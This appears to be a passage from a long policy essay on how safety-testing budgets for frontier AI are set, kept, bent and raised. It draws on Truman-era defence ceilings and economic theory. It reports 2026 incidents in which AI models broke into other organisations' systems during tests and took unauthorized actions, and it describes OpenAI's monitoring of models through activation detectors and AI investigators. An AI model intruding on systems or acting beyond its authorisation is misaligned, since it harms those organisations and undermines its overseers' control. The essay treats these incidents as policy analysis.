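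The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026, even though the EU AI Office had trouble filling its posts. The bans on certain uses of AI also stayed in force. Most of the transparency rules started in August 2026 as planned, with a short grace period for existing systems that have to mark AI-generated content. The delay therefore does not help a company like the invented one, which has to test a frontier model.

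Postponing a requirement only helps if someone uses the extra time to prepare for it. A government that delays a duty for lack of capacity should publish what it will have ready and by when, for instance a finished standard in six months and a staffed authority in twelve. If it misses the first date, it still has time to add people or money before the new deadline.

### Honest revisions and rules that bend to budgets

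Some people think a company should openly weaken a requirement it won't meet. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. An unfunded testing rule can do harm because customers and legislators may believe that the tests are taking place. Staff may also stop taking the rest of the policy seriously.

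The opposing argument is that a requirement is supposed to push a company to raise its budget. Suppose that the invented company's next release is worth $50 million and that its rules forbid the release without $9 million of tests. The finance director then has a strong reason to find the missing $6 million. If everyone knows that the company will relax its rules to fit the budget, it loses nothing by refusing the money. GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without doing enough to make up for it.

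Which argument is right depends mostly on whether the requirement is impossible or just expensive. Keeping an impossible requirement puts no useful pressure on anyone, since no budget would satisfy it, but revising an expensive one removes pressure that might have got it funded. ASL-3 proved affordable once Anthropic had to meet it, which is a reason to be sceptical when a company gives up the next level without publishing a cost estimate.

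Anthropic has tried to keep some of the pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on. It promises to avoid weakening goals simply because it can't achieve them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. But the company chose goals that it thought it could achieve, and missing one would not stop a release.

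### Four tests for a revision

A reviewer can learn a lot about a revision from how the company made it.

A company should tell outsiders about a weaker requirement before it takes effect, and well before releasing any model that benefits from it. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect. The company's November decision that it had met the automated research threshold appeared in an amendment to its share prospectus, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Thirty days' notice would be reasonable for weaker rules, while stricter rules could start at once.

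An explanation for changing a requirement should distinguish new evidence about the danger from a lack of resources. It helps to ask the people who made the change whether they would have made it with twice the budget. If not, they should publish what the old requirement would have cost, and the executive who set the budget should sign the revision. Anthropic's 2024 explanation did this fairly well, since it admitted that a deadline had led to rushed work. It would have been better if it had also considered more testers as an alternative to a longer interval.

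Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online and archives former roadmap goals with their original wording and target dates. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. These are good practices, but the March 2025 update shows that a complete archive can still leave readers uninformed. The summary of a revision should therefore begin with a list of the duties it removes.

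METR's work on the August report is a promising example of outside review, because METR saw private data and published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. However, METR was judging a risk assessment, not the decision to rewrite the policy. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether the results were good. To review a policy revision, an outside reviewer would need the old and new texts, the cost estimate and the budget, and should identify anything the new text allows that the old one did not.

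A series of small changes can pass all four tests and still remove most of a requirement. If three revisions each keep 80% of the work the previous version required, about half of the original work is left. A reviewer should therefore compare a new version with the first one as well as with the one it replaces.

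## Judging whether a ceiling will last

A company can rewrite its safety rules to fit this year's budget and then get a different budget next year. Anyone planning safety work under a ceiling therefore has to judge how long it will last. A ceiling is credible if the people working under it believe it will hold, and stable if it does hold as conditions change.

A ceiling can last even if the people working under it don't believe it will, and they can believe in one that is later raised. Suppose a company tells its testers that they will get $3 million for each of the next two models. If they don't believe it, they may start $5 million worth of tests, expecting to get the rest later. If the limit then holds, they will have spent $3 million on tests they can't finish. If they do believe it, they will plan for only $3 million. If an alarming incident then leads the directors to offer $9 million,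 the team will have no test designs or job candidates ready and may be unable to use the money in time.

### Promises that are best to make and best to break

Some limits are hard to believe because breaking them later will clearly be sensible. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce differs from the best one to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

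One of their examples is a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain. Suppose that 100 families would each gain $20,000 by living there, that a flood will eventually do $100,000 of damage to each house, and that a levee costs $4 million. The government announces that it will never build one.

- If the families believe this, they compare a gain of $20,000 with a loss of $100,000 and build elsewhere. Nobody loses anything.
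- If they don't believe it, they build. The government must then choose between $10 million of damage and a $4 million levee, so it builds the levee. The families gain $2 million and taxpayers lose $4 million.

The government does what is best at each step and still ends up $2 million worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind. Kydland and Prescott trace this to a missing term:

full effect of a later decision = effect from then on + effect on what people did earlier because they expected it

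By the later date, people have already acted, so a policymaker who then picks the best option ignores the last term. A policymaker can do this without being foolish or short-sighted.

A safety ceiling can fail in the same way. The invented company's finance director might announce a firm limit of $3 million to get the testers to reuse old tests where they can. But if the tests need another $1 million on release day, and each week of delay costs $2 million, the director will pay. If the testers can see this in advance, they have less reason to economise.

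A pledge to spend more can also fail, and Kydland and Prescott's example of patents is a closer match for this case. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Now suppose an AI company pledges $20 million of compute to safety research, and the pledge attracts researchers worth $30 million to it. The company gains $10 million by making the pledge and keeping it. But after the researchers have joined, keeping the pledge still costs $20 million, while breaking it might cost only $5 million in lost trust. Researchers who foresee this won't join, and the company misses out on the $10 million gain.

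OpenAI could gain recruits and public goodwill from its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute long before it had to deliver most of that compute. That timing does not establish why the Superalignment team reportedly got so little of it. A developer that promises to withhold a model until all its tests are complete may likewise be tempted to break the promise once the model is ready to sell.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them. They also wanted the rules to be slow and difficult to change except in an emergency, and suggested a two-year delay before new economic rules took effect. A safety budget needs the emergency exception, because it would be dangerous if it could not rise after a serious discovery, but the exception also gives control of the limit to whoever can declare an emergency.

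### When people expect a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied how organisations behave when they expect someone to cover their losses. State-owned firms in socialist economies had budgets on paper, but their managers paid little attention to costs because they knew the government would rarely let the firms fail. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

Suppose a public testing centre has $10 million and can start either a $10 million programme or a $14 million one. If it starts the larger programme and the ministry pays the difference, it gains $4 million worth of testing. If the ministry refuses, the centre has to abandon half-finished work and loses $6 million worth. Let q be the chance of a rescue. The larger programme is the better gamble when:

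q × 4 > (1 − q) × 6

This is true when q is above 60%. The written ceiling is $10 million in every case, but it restrains the centre only if its managers think a rescue is unlikely enough.

At an AI company, the rescue may be a waiver. Suppose a company's rules forbid a release without $9 million of tests, but the testers have only $3 million and the product managers control the other $6 million. If the managers withhold it, executives may enforce the rules, which would delay the release at a cost of $20 million, or they may waive the tests. The managers can expect to save money by withholding the $6 million if they think a waiver is more than 70% likely. The testers' budget is then fixed but the requirement can be waived, and the public bears the risk.

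Raising or waiving a ceiling is sometimes right. If a model unexpectedly shows a dangerous ability, for example, it would be absurd to refuse the testers more money in order to teach them discipline. A reviewer should therefore ask what prompted each increase or waiver. New evidence about the danger is a good reason, but a predictable cost is usually a bad one.

### Truman's $14.4 billion ceiling

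American defence budgets around 1950 are an unusually well-documented case of a ceiling on security spending that failed. *Strategy, politics, and defense budgets* (Schilling, Hammond and Snyder, 1962) contains separate studies of President Truman's budget for fiscal 1950, the rearmament paper NSC 68, and the "New Look" that President Eisenhower introduced in 1953. *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, Steven Rearden's official history for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, covers Truman's budgets in detail.

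In May 1948 Truman told his military leaders that he wanted the defence budget to level off at around $15 billion in fiscal 1950, which began in July 1949. The White House set aside $525 million of this for stockpiling raw materials. That left the armed forces $14.475 billion, a figure officials usually gave as $14.4 billion. Truman was worried about inflation and deficits. In his January 1949 budget message, he acknowledged denying many requests that would "normally be desirable" (Truman Library, 1949).

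James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, wanted an official study of how much military strength the world situation required, and hoped to base the budget on it. Truman agreed to the study but not to using it that way. He told Forrestal to get the Army, Navy and Air Force to agree on a programme within the budget limit.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had meanwhile approved a plan for war with the Soviet Union, code-named HALFMOON, that took no account of cost. It envisaged air attacks from Britain, Okinawa and the area around Cairo and Suez, and naval operations in the Mediterranean. The requests in the second half of 1948 started from that plan and came down in steps:

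| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| The three services' separate requests, August | $28.8bn |
| A joint committee of senior officers, 1 October | $23.6bn |
| The Navy's version of a reduced budget, early October | $16.5bn |
| The Army and Air Force's version, early October | $15.8bn |
| A compromise that Forrestal supported, November | $16.9bn |
| Truman's ceiling | $14.4bn |

The joint committee estimated that just maintaining the existing forces and their readiness would cost $18.6 billion, because of inflation and the cost of new aircraft. The Army's chief then proposed giving up operations in the eastern Mediterranean, which would save about $6.5 billion. The Navy objected because it wanted aircraft carriers for those operations. Forrestal warned Truman that with $14.4 billion, the country would have no forces for the Mediterranean and could only launch air strikes from England.

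The services reduced the plan, but they never accepted the smaller version as good enough. When the chiefs tentatively divided the $14.4 billion in October, they called it "insufficient to implement national policy in any probable war situation".

They also had reasons to expect more money. After a war scare in the spring of 1948, Truman had approved about $3 billion extra for fiscal 1949. His budget director had told Forrestal that the new limit might change if the international situation did. In October Truman let Forrestal prepare a larger budget to hold in reserve. Forrestal relied on such signals when he made the chiefs promises that he could not keep.

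Forrestal looked for allies, but Secretary of State George Marshall twice declined to back him. On 1 December Forrestal sent Truman budgets of $14.4 billion, $16.9 billion and $23 billion and recommended the middle one. It would have paid for two more Army divisions, 32 more warships and 11 more Air Force groups than the ceiling allowed. Truman chose $14.4 billion the next day. A week later, Forrestal and the chiefs explained their case to him in a meeting of less than an hour, but he did not change his mind.

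Congress tried to overrule Truman by adding money for more Air Force groups. In his October 1949 signing statement, held in the Truman Library, he objected that this would unbalance the defence programme and commit the country to much higher spending later. He then refused to spend the extra money. The ceiling held, although the services had planned and lobbied as if it would be raised.

### How the ceiling collapsed

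Dwight Eisenhower, as temporary adviser to the Joint Chiefs, had spent months fitting the services' requests into an expected fiscal 1951 defence budget of $15 billion. But in July 1949 Truman, whose advisers were forecasting a recession and large deficits, limited it to $13 billion. Eisenhower complained in his diary of the "inability to plan for a given amount of money". Repeated cuts to a limit can waste as much planning as the expectation that it will rise.

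This time the services gave in. Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal in March, enforced the limit firmly, and in September the military submitted a budget of $13.04 billion. A committee of senior officials concluded that, with better management, this budget would keep American forces at about the same strength. It wrote its report before the government announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The ceiling stayed in place after that news and after the communist victory in China. In February 1950, Johnson was still telling his staff to assume no more than $13 billion for fiscal 1952.

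Officials responded to the bad news by arguing for larger forces, but the budget at first barely changed. Truman asked for a review of strategy, and in April 1950 a group of State and Defense Department officials gave him the paper known as NSC 68. It warned of growing Soviet strength and called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces. It didn't include a cost estimate, and Gordon Gray, the secretary of the Army, called it incomplete without at least a general idea of the size or cost of the forces. Later that month, after Eisenhower had told senators that the budget left gaps, Johnson asked Congress for another $350 million, an increase of less than 3%.

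North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By the time Congress passed the regular budget of about $13.3 billion in late August, the administration was preparing to ask for $10 billion more for defence and military aid to allies, the first of several such requests. Truman dismissed Johnson in September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman's War* describes how Johnson cut deeply into the military's capabilities while claiming to cut waste, although Truman had set the ceiling that Johnson enforced.

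The $13 billion ceiling was therefore more credible than its predecessor but less stable. People had adjusted to it, but it lasted only until a war began. *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham 1997) notes that most accounts of the build-up concentrate on NSC 68, and compares international and domestic political explanations. The budget history suggests that NSC 68 alone could not break the ceiling, but it gave officials an argument for a much larger military before the war made the money available.

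More money did not close the gap between requests and budgets. Time's *ARMED FORCES* reported that Truman's later wartime budget was about $49 billion, still $10 billion less than the services considered necessary. This is a reason to be careful about using the services' 1948 requests as a measure of what the country needed.

The collapse also does not prove that $14.4 billion was too little. Rearden judges that the intelligence before Korea never clearly showed that American security was in serious jeopardy. Time's *Background For War*, which blamed the ceiling for American weakness, conceded it was debatable whether the money Forrestal wanted would have bought adequate forces. The case against the $13 billion ceiling is somewhat stronger, because the armed forces shrank by about 12% in the 17 months before the invasion.

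### Eisenhower's longer-lasting ceilings

Eisenhower had learned in 1949 how a tight budget would affect strategy. That July he wrote to Johnson that the cuts made greater reliance on long-range bombing unavoidable, and asked him to protect the bombers even if other forces suffered.

As president from January 1953, Eisenhower applied this idea to all defence policy. The *History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Volume Three* presents a sound economy as the foundation of his national policy, and its publisher's description calls his concern with balancing the budget "almost an obsession". His New Look put the ability to retaliate, mainly with atomic weapons, ahead of balanced conventional forces, according to the history published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The “New Look”* adds that the strategy was meant to avoid open-ended troop commitments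 around the world. The United States would choose how and where to respond to an attack.

HALFMOON had called for operations that the budget could not support, so every cut left a visible shortfall. A strategy of retaliation changed the requirement itself. It needed fewer soldiers, so a smaller army was no longer clear evidence that the plan had failed.

Eisenhower also had military leaders who would work this way. The National Interest's *How Eisenhower Reshaped the Joint Chiefs and U.S. Military Strategy* reports that only one of the chiefs he inherited could reasonably expect to serve well into his first term. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the new chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, took on turning budget guidance into strategy. After Neil McElroy became defence secretary in October 1957, the services still presented budgets that fitted the $38 billion ceiling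 set by his predecessor, and could then say what they wanted beyond it. This let the chiefs state their objections without leaving the plan unfinished.

The rewritten strategy was not the only reason these ceilings lasted longer. A limit of $38 billion was more than two and a half times Truman's, before adjusting for inflation. As Fordham observes, American military spending never returned to its pre-1950 level in real terms. Eisenhower also faced no new war on the scale of Korea. If he had, his reliance on atomic retaliation might have forced him either to use atomic weapons or to pay quickly for the conventional forces he had cut.

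### Five conditions for a lasting ceiling

The two presidents' budgets suggest five conditions that help a ceiling last. Only a changed plan is direct evidence of prudence, and only if the new plan is good.

| Condition | Truman, 1948–50 | Eisenhower, from 1953 | What it says about the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners change the plan to match | Partly: they cut operations, but the chiefs called the first budget insufficient | Yes: retaliation took priority over balanced forces | Prudent if the new plan still protects people |
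| No event exposes the shortfall | Failed in June 1950 | No new war on Korea's scale | May only mean that the cost is hidden |
| People who want more cannot appeal over the budget-setter | Appeals to Truman and Congress failed | The president set the priorities and had mostly new chiefs | Hides the cost if objections go unheard |
| Rivals do not force a change | Soviet advances added pressure, and North Korea's attack broke the ceiling | The strategy did not try to match Soviet ground forces | Lowers the pressure, but does not show that the budget is adequate |
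| The harm falls on others | Soldiers and Koreans suffered, but voters could also blame the president | Much of the risk of nuclear war fell on people abroad | Hides the cost from whoever sets the budget |

The invented company could fit its plan to a $3 million budget by selling the new model only to a few customers it has checked, with no access to biology functions, which would reduce both the danger and the testing needed. It could instead keep the planned release and replace "test for three dangers" with "test adequately" in its rules. Either change would make the ceiling easier to keep, but only the restricted release would protect anyone. A reviewer can ask what the company now does differently because it has less money.

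**No exposing event.** A few quiet years are weak evidence that a budget is large enough. Suppose that an event exposes an inadequate safety budget with a chance of 20% a year, and that an adequate budget has a 5% chance of a similar event:

chance of three quiet years = (1 − yearly chance)³

An inadequate budget lasts three years 51% of the time, and an adequate one 86%. If the odds that a budget is adequate start out even, seeing it last three years raises the probability to only 63%. CAISI's budget has stayed flat at $10 million for three years, which is no stronger evidence that it is adequate.

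Safety testing budgets are also hard to judge because they pay for the people who would notice that the budget was too small. North Korea's army would have exposed a weak defence however much the Pentagon spent on looking for weaknesses, but an underfunded testing team may miss a fault. If a small budget cuts the yearly chance of exposure from 20% to 10%, there is a 73% chance that three years will pass without revealing that the budget is inadequate. Three years without exposure then raise the probability that the budget is adequate only from 50% to 54%.

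A budget is easier to enforce when departments can't appeal it, and ending appeals can stop them from treating every decision as the start of a negotiation. Forrestal could take his case to the president, and Air Force supporters could take theirs to Congress. General Carl Spaatz, a former head of the Air Force, argued that the service secretaries should lose their right to appeal to the president and the budget bureau, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But without appeals, the people at the top hear less about the problems the limit causes.

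A company's testers usually have fewer ways to challenge a budget ceiling than Forrestal did. Jan Leike complained publicly about a lack of compute at OpenAI only after he resigned. A sensible compromise is to make the budget final for a fixed period but require the directors to read the testers' objections and record why they rejected them.

Commercial competition can keep a safety ceiling low for years. When a rival releases a better model, an AI company has a reason to spend more on its own next model, and safety teams compete for the same chips and engineers. Military competition had the opposite effect on Truman's ceiling on defence spending, which it helped to break, because a government has a reason to spend more on defence when a rival grows stronger. Commercial competition can also raise a safety ceiling if a rival wins customers by being safer, or if its better testing persuades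 a regulator to expect the same from everyone.

A ceiling on safety spending can be very stable when most of the expected harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a release has an expected harm of $100 million, of which $5 million would fall on the company, and $6 million of tests left out of the budget would halve both amounts. The tests would save society $50 million but the company only $2.5 million, so the company could refuse to fund them indefinitely without misjudging its own interests. Society would lose a net $44 million each time it refused.

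A planner can use the conditions to judge what would end a particular ceiling. If the ceiling depends mainly on luck, the team should keep a costed list of the tests it would add after an incident, since several companies moved staff or compute to safety after the incidents of 2026. If the ceiling depends on harm falling on others, waiting for the company to change its mind is unlikely to help.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

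Two presidents of one country are too few to test five conditions, especially when the conditions were drawn from those same two presidencies. Truman's and Eisenhower's budgets differed in size, strategy, personnel and luck, so comparing them can't show how much each condition contributed.

AI also changes faster than defence did. The Pentagon began work on each budget about 18 months before the year it covered. If new models kept appearing every ten weeks, as Anthropic's recent ones have, seven or eight could come out in that time, and about ten during Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay. A ceiling that suited the tests at approval might be far too low by the time the team spent the money, even if nobody had broken a promise. It is probably better for an AI company to fix the dates on which it reconsiders its safety budget than to fix the amount for years.

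Company budgets are also mostly private. Historians can compare Truman's ceiling with the chiefs' requests because officials kept the papers and Congress held hearings. OpenAI did not publish its quarterly decisions on its teams' compute, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept to a limit, or use its record to judge whether to believe the next limit it set.

Defence planners could count divisions, ships and air groups, but that didn't settle how many were enough. *The Politics of National Security Budgeting* (Adams, 2010) quotes Schilling's description of the defence budget as a problem with a rational solution, found by working out the dangers, the national goals, the available means and the consequences of using them. In 1948 the services and the president attempted roughly that and still disagreed by a factor of two. AI companies have less to guide them, because nobody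 knows how much another 1,000 test runs or ten more safety researchers would reduce the chance of a disaster. An AI safety ceiling can therefore last a long time because nobody can show that it is too low.

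## Raising a ceiling and making the increase last

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved resources from building new models to safety work. They could reverse the shift just as quickly, so a planner needs to know how large the increases in safety resources were and what might make them last.

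### OpenAI's extra compute for safety

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the company's two-week training pause in August, along with broader monitoring, which is a continuing cost. Until then the company had monitored its internal use of frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all such runs and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and they should pause the activity if they can't.

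OpenAI said its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute used to run models rather than train them) that it monitors. The figure is not a share of the company's total compute, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much of that total it monitors. The article also reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

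Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave a company-wide figure in an interview with MIT Technology Review. He said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The two figures fit together like this:

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × share of all compute that is monitored

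If monitoring used the whole 5% to 10%, OpenAI would be monitoring 25% to 50% of all its compute. Chen's figure also covers other safety work, so the monitored share is probably smaller.

A shift of that size can greatly increase a safety budget. The invented company used 10 million GPU-hours a quarter, of which 250,000 went purely to safety. Moving 5% to 10% of the total to safety would add 500,000 to 1 million GPU-hours, making its safety compute three to five times as large.

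Chen spoke a few days after OpenAI had paused training again, this time on its latest models. Chips are easier to spare while the largest training runs are on hold, but those runs will need them back when they restart. Chen also said that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier, so it is unlikely to accept a long delay that its rivals don't share.

Some OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training, according to a New York Times report mentioned in Newsroom America's summary. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI recognised a need to move faster.

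More compute for one safety task can also mean less for another. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) estimated that the compute for OpenAI's investigation cost between about $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. The higher figure is as much as CAISI has for a year, including its loan. But Fortune noted that OpenAI may have taken the compute from its existing research budget. If some of it came from alignment research, safety work grew by less than the investigation's cost suggests.

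OpenAI's new security rules created a similar problem. The company stopped many research jobs, including some safety research, until staff could move them to better-protected systems. It decided to move safety and alignment work first. This kind of priority needs no extra chips and can help a small team a lot, but the benefit lasts only as long as there is a queue.

### Anthropic's delay and its transfer of staff

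In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it not to pause work on its most capable models, The Next Web reports. On 1 September, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The two statements are consistent because the pause covered only some training. But most of that training had resumed by the time the public learned of the pause, so outsiders could not have checked the pause while it was happening.

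On 30 November, Anthropic went further and moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted to protect its model better against theft and improve the model's alignment before starting.

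Anthropic had previously moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. That is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but the change is much larger relative to the safety teams if Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 safety staff was roughly right.

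Moving existing staff avoids the months of recruitment that slow public bodies. Many of these staff came from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, so they already understand the systems they will secure. But they can't necessarily replace other specialists, such as the biologists who write the invented company's tests.

Much of Anthropic's new work is also about security. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures make a dangerous model harder to steal but do little to establish how it would behave. Any count of the 100 transfers should therefore separate security work from work on model behavior.

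Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing continued. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued after OpenAI's August pause that a company should take the time it needs to meet a safety standard, not a fixed number of weeks. Amodei's condition follows that principle, but Anthropic would have to publish the standard before restarting training for others to judge whether it had kept to the principle.

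### A 14-day wait where Anthropic recommends 60 to 90

Anthropic's November announcement also contains a shortfall. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic itself is trying a wait of 14 days. That is 16% to 23% of the recommended time, a difference of 46 to 76 days.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People would have time to study each model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic's own rule covers newly trained models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work. Under the proposed law, a qualified agency could extend the wait.

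Fourteen days include 10 working days, half the 20 in the Code of Practice. A 60-day wait would give testers just about enough time to find the kind of capabilities that GPT-4's testers noticed only after two months.

Amodei wants a law because of competition. He called even the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are usually within a year. By that reasoning, a company that waited 60 to 90 days on its own could lose its lead, while a law would hold back all American developers equally.

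The cost of waiting is smaller than the number of days suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, then:

days lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/k)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
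| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

If Anthropic's next model speeds up research by only a tenth, the company could wait the full 60 days and lose less than a week. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company would lose a month by waiting, and another after each similar advance. But that is also the kind of model people most need time to study. A company that wanted to go beyond 14 days on its own could set longer waits for models that bring bigger improvements.

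Before the November announcement, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a comment on Amodei's first essay about pacing AI, argued that the only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was to let outsiders watch it, and that any real slowing depended on others. The training delay partly answers this objection. The objection still applies to the waiting period, because Anthropic commits itself to the shorter wait and recommends the longer one for everybody.

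Others doubt that anyone could enforce a limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares Amodei's idea with the SALT treaties, which limited the missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to an international limit on the rate of progress. A waiting period is easier to check, since an inspector at the company can look up when a model was finished and which jobs it has worked on since. The inspector would still need access to those records, and China would have to admit inspectors too.

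### Why public money moved more slowly

By mid-2026, models such as Claude Mythos Preview had already shown that AI could carry out complex cyberattacks, but CAISI's appropriation was still at most $10 million. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The comparison is fair about speed, but governments also differ from companies in who has to agree to a budget increase and who pays for it.

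The Irish Times described OpenAI executives who decide on requests for computing credits. They can grant a safety team's request in an afternoon. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, then extended its monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. It announced the changes on 18 August. The administration and Congress must both agree to a budget increase for CAISI, and the process starts more than a year before the money arrives.

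The burden also falls on different people. At OpenAI, researchers waited longer for their experiments and the company paid for monitoring. In return, the company reduced the chance of another incident that would damage its business. Public money for testing has to come from taxpayers or other programmes. The benefit is spread over everyone whom a disaster might have harmed, and few voters will notice an attack that better testing prevented.

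One advantage of slow budget decisions is that they are also slow to reverse. If Congress raised CAISI's funding to $28 million, the next stopgap law would start from that figure. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked this protection because the company reassessed its compute every quarter. A company can protect a raised safety budget in the same way by making it the default until the directors decide otherwise.

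### Ways to protect an increase

An increase is more likely to last if someone outside the budget process can find out whether the resources arrived. The main methods differ a lot in this respect:

| Method | Who could check that the resources arrived | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced budget | The company's board and internal auditors | Records of allocations, transfers and refused requests |
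| Fees on developers | Legislators and government auditors | The testing body's income and spending |
| Published safety frameworks | State officials, journalists and employees | A resource figure in the framework |
| Mandatory audits | An independent auditor | The company's cost estimate and its actual spending |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators working inside the company | Current records of compute and staff |
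| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | A minimum standard for the safety team |

Managers cannot move a ring-fenced budget to other uses without a formal decision. The invented company's directors might raise the testing budget from $3 million to $9 million and ring-fence it. Anyone who wanted to take $2 million back for a product launch would then need a recorded vote of the directors. The directors could still approve the cut, but their vote would leave a dated record with names, which a quiet refusal mid-quarter does not.

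The choice of unit matters as much as the vote. A fixed number of GPU-hours shrinks as a share of the total when the company buys more chips, as happened with OpenAI's 2023 pledge. A budget set as a ratio, like the one in OpenAI's monitoring, grows with the work it is meant to protect, without anybody having to ask for more. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If the company monitored all of it at 20% of the inference cost, the monitoring budget would be at least $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for each of the heaviest users.

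But holding OpenAI to a 20% ratio would waste compute if it found a way to monitor the same activity equally well with 5%. It is better to specify what must be monitored, such as every run with tools, and let the amount of compute vary. A protected amount of compute makes more sense for research, where nobody can list the necessary jobs in advance.

### Fees on AI developers

Fees can give a public testing body money that doesn't depend entirely on the annual budget. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. The law makes those fees conditional on Congress keeping up its own funding, so that legislators can't simply replace tax money with fees.

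For AI developers, the fees would be small. Six large developers could cover IFP's $84 million estimate for CAISI by paying $14 million a year each, which is about 0.16% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A fee could also rise with the number of models a developer submits, so the testers' budget would grow with their workload.

A body funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. The risk is smaller if the fee is compulsory and the same whatever the tests find, because a developer then can't punish the testers by taking its money elsewhere. Congress would also have to let CAISI spend the fees on higher salaries, or they would be subject to the same hiring limits as appropriated money.

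### State laws on frameworks and audits

California and New York rely mainly on publication requirements. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 already requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell a state official that safety testers never received their funding.

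Neither state can enforce a resource promise that a company hasn't made, and safety frameworks don't usually include a budget. The penalties are also low compared with the cost of testing. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. If the invented company's framework promised all $9 million of tests and the company withheld $6 million, it would save $5 million even after paying the maximum fine. Reputational damage and later fines might outweigh that saving.

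Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors are scarce because few people outside the companies can judge a test of a frontier model. Checking the resources is easier, because an ordinary accountant could establish that the testers asked for $9 million and received $3 million. Only judging whether $3 million was enough requires an AI specialist. Companies whose testers have produced an itemised estimate could therefore start with a resource audit well before 2028.

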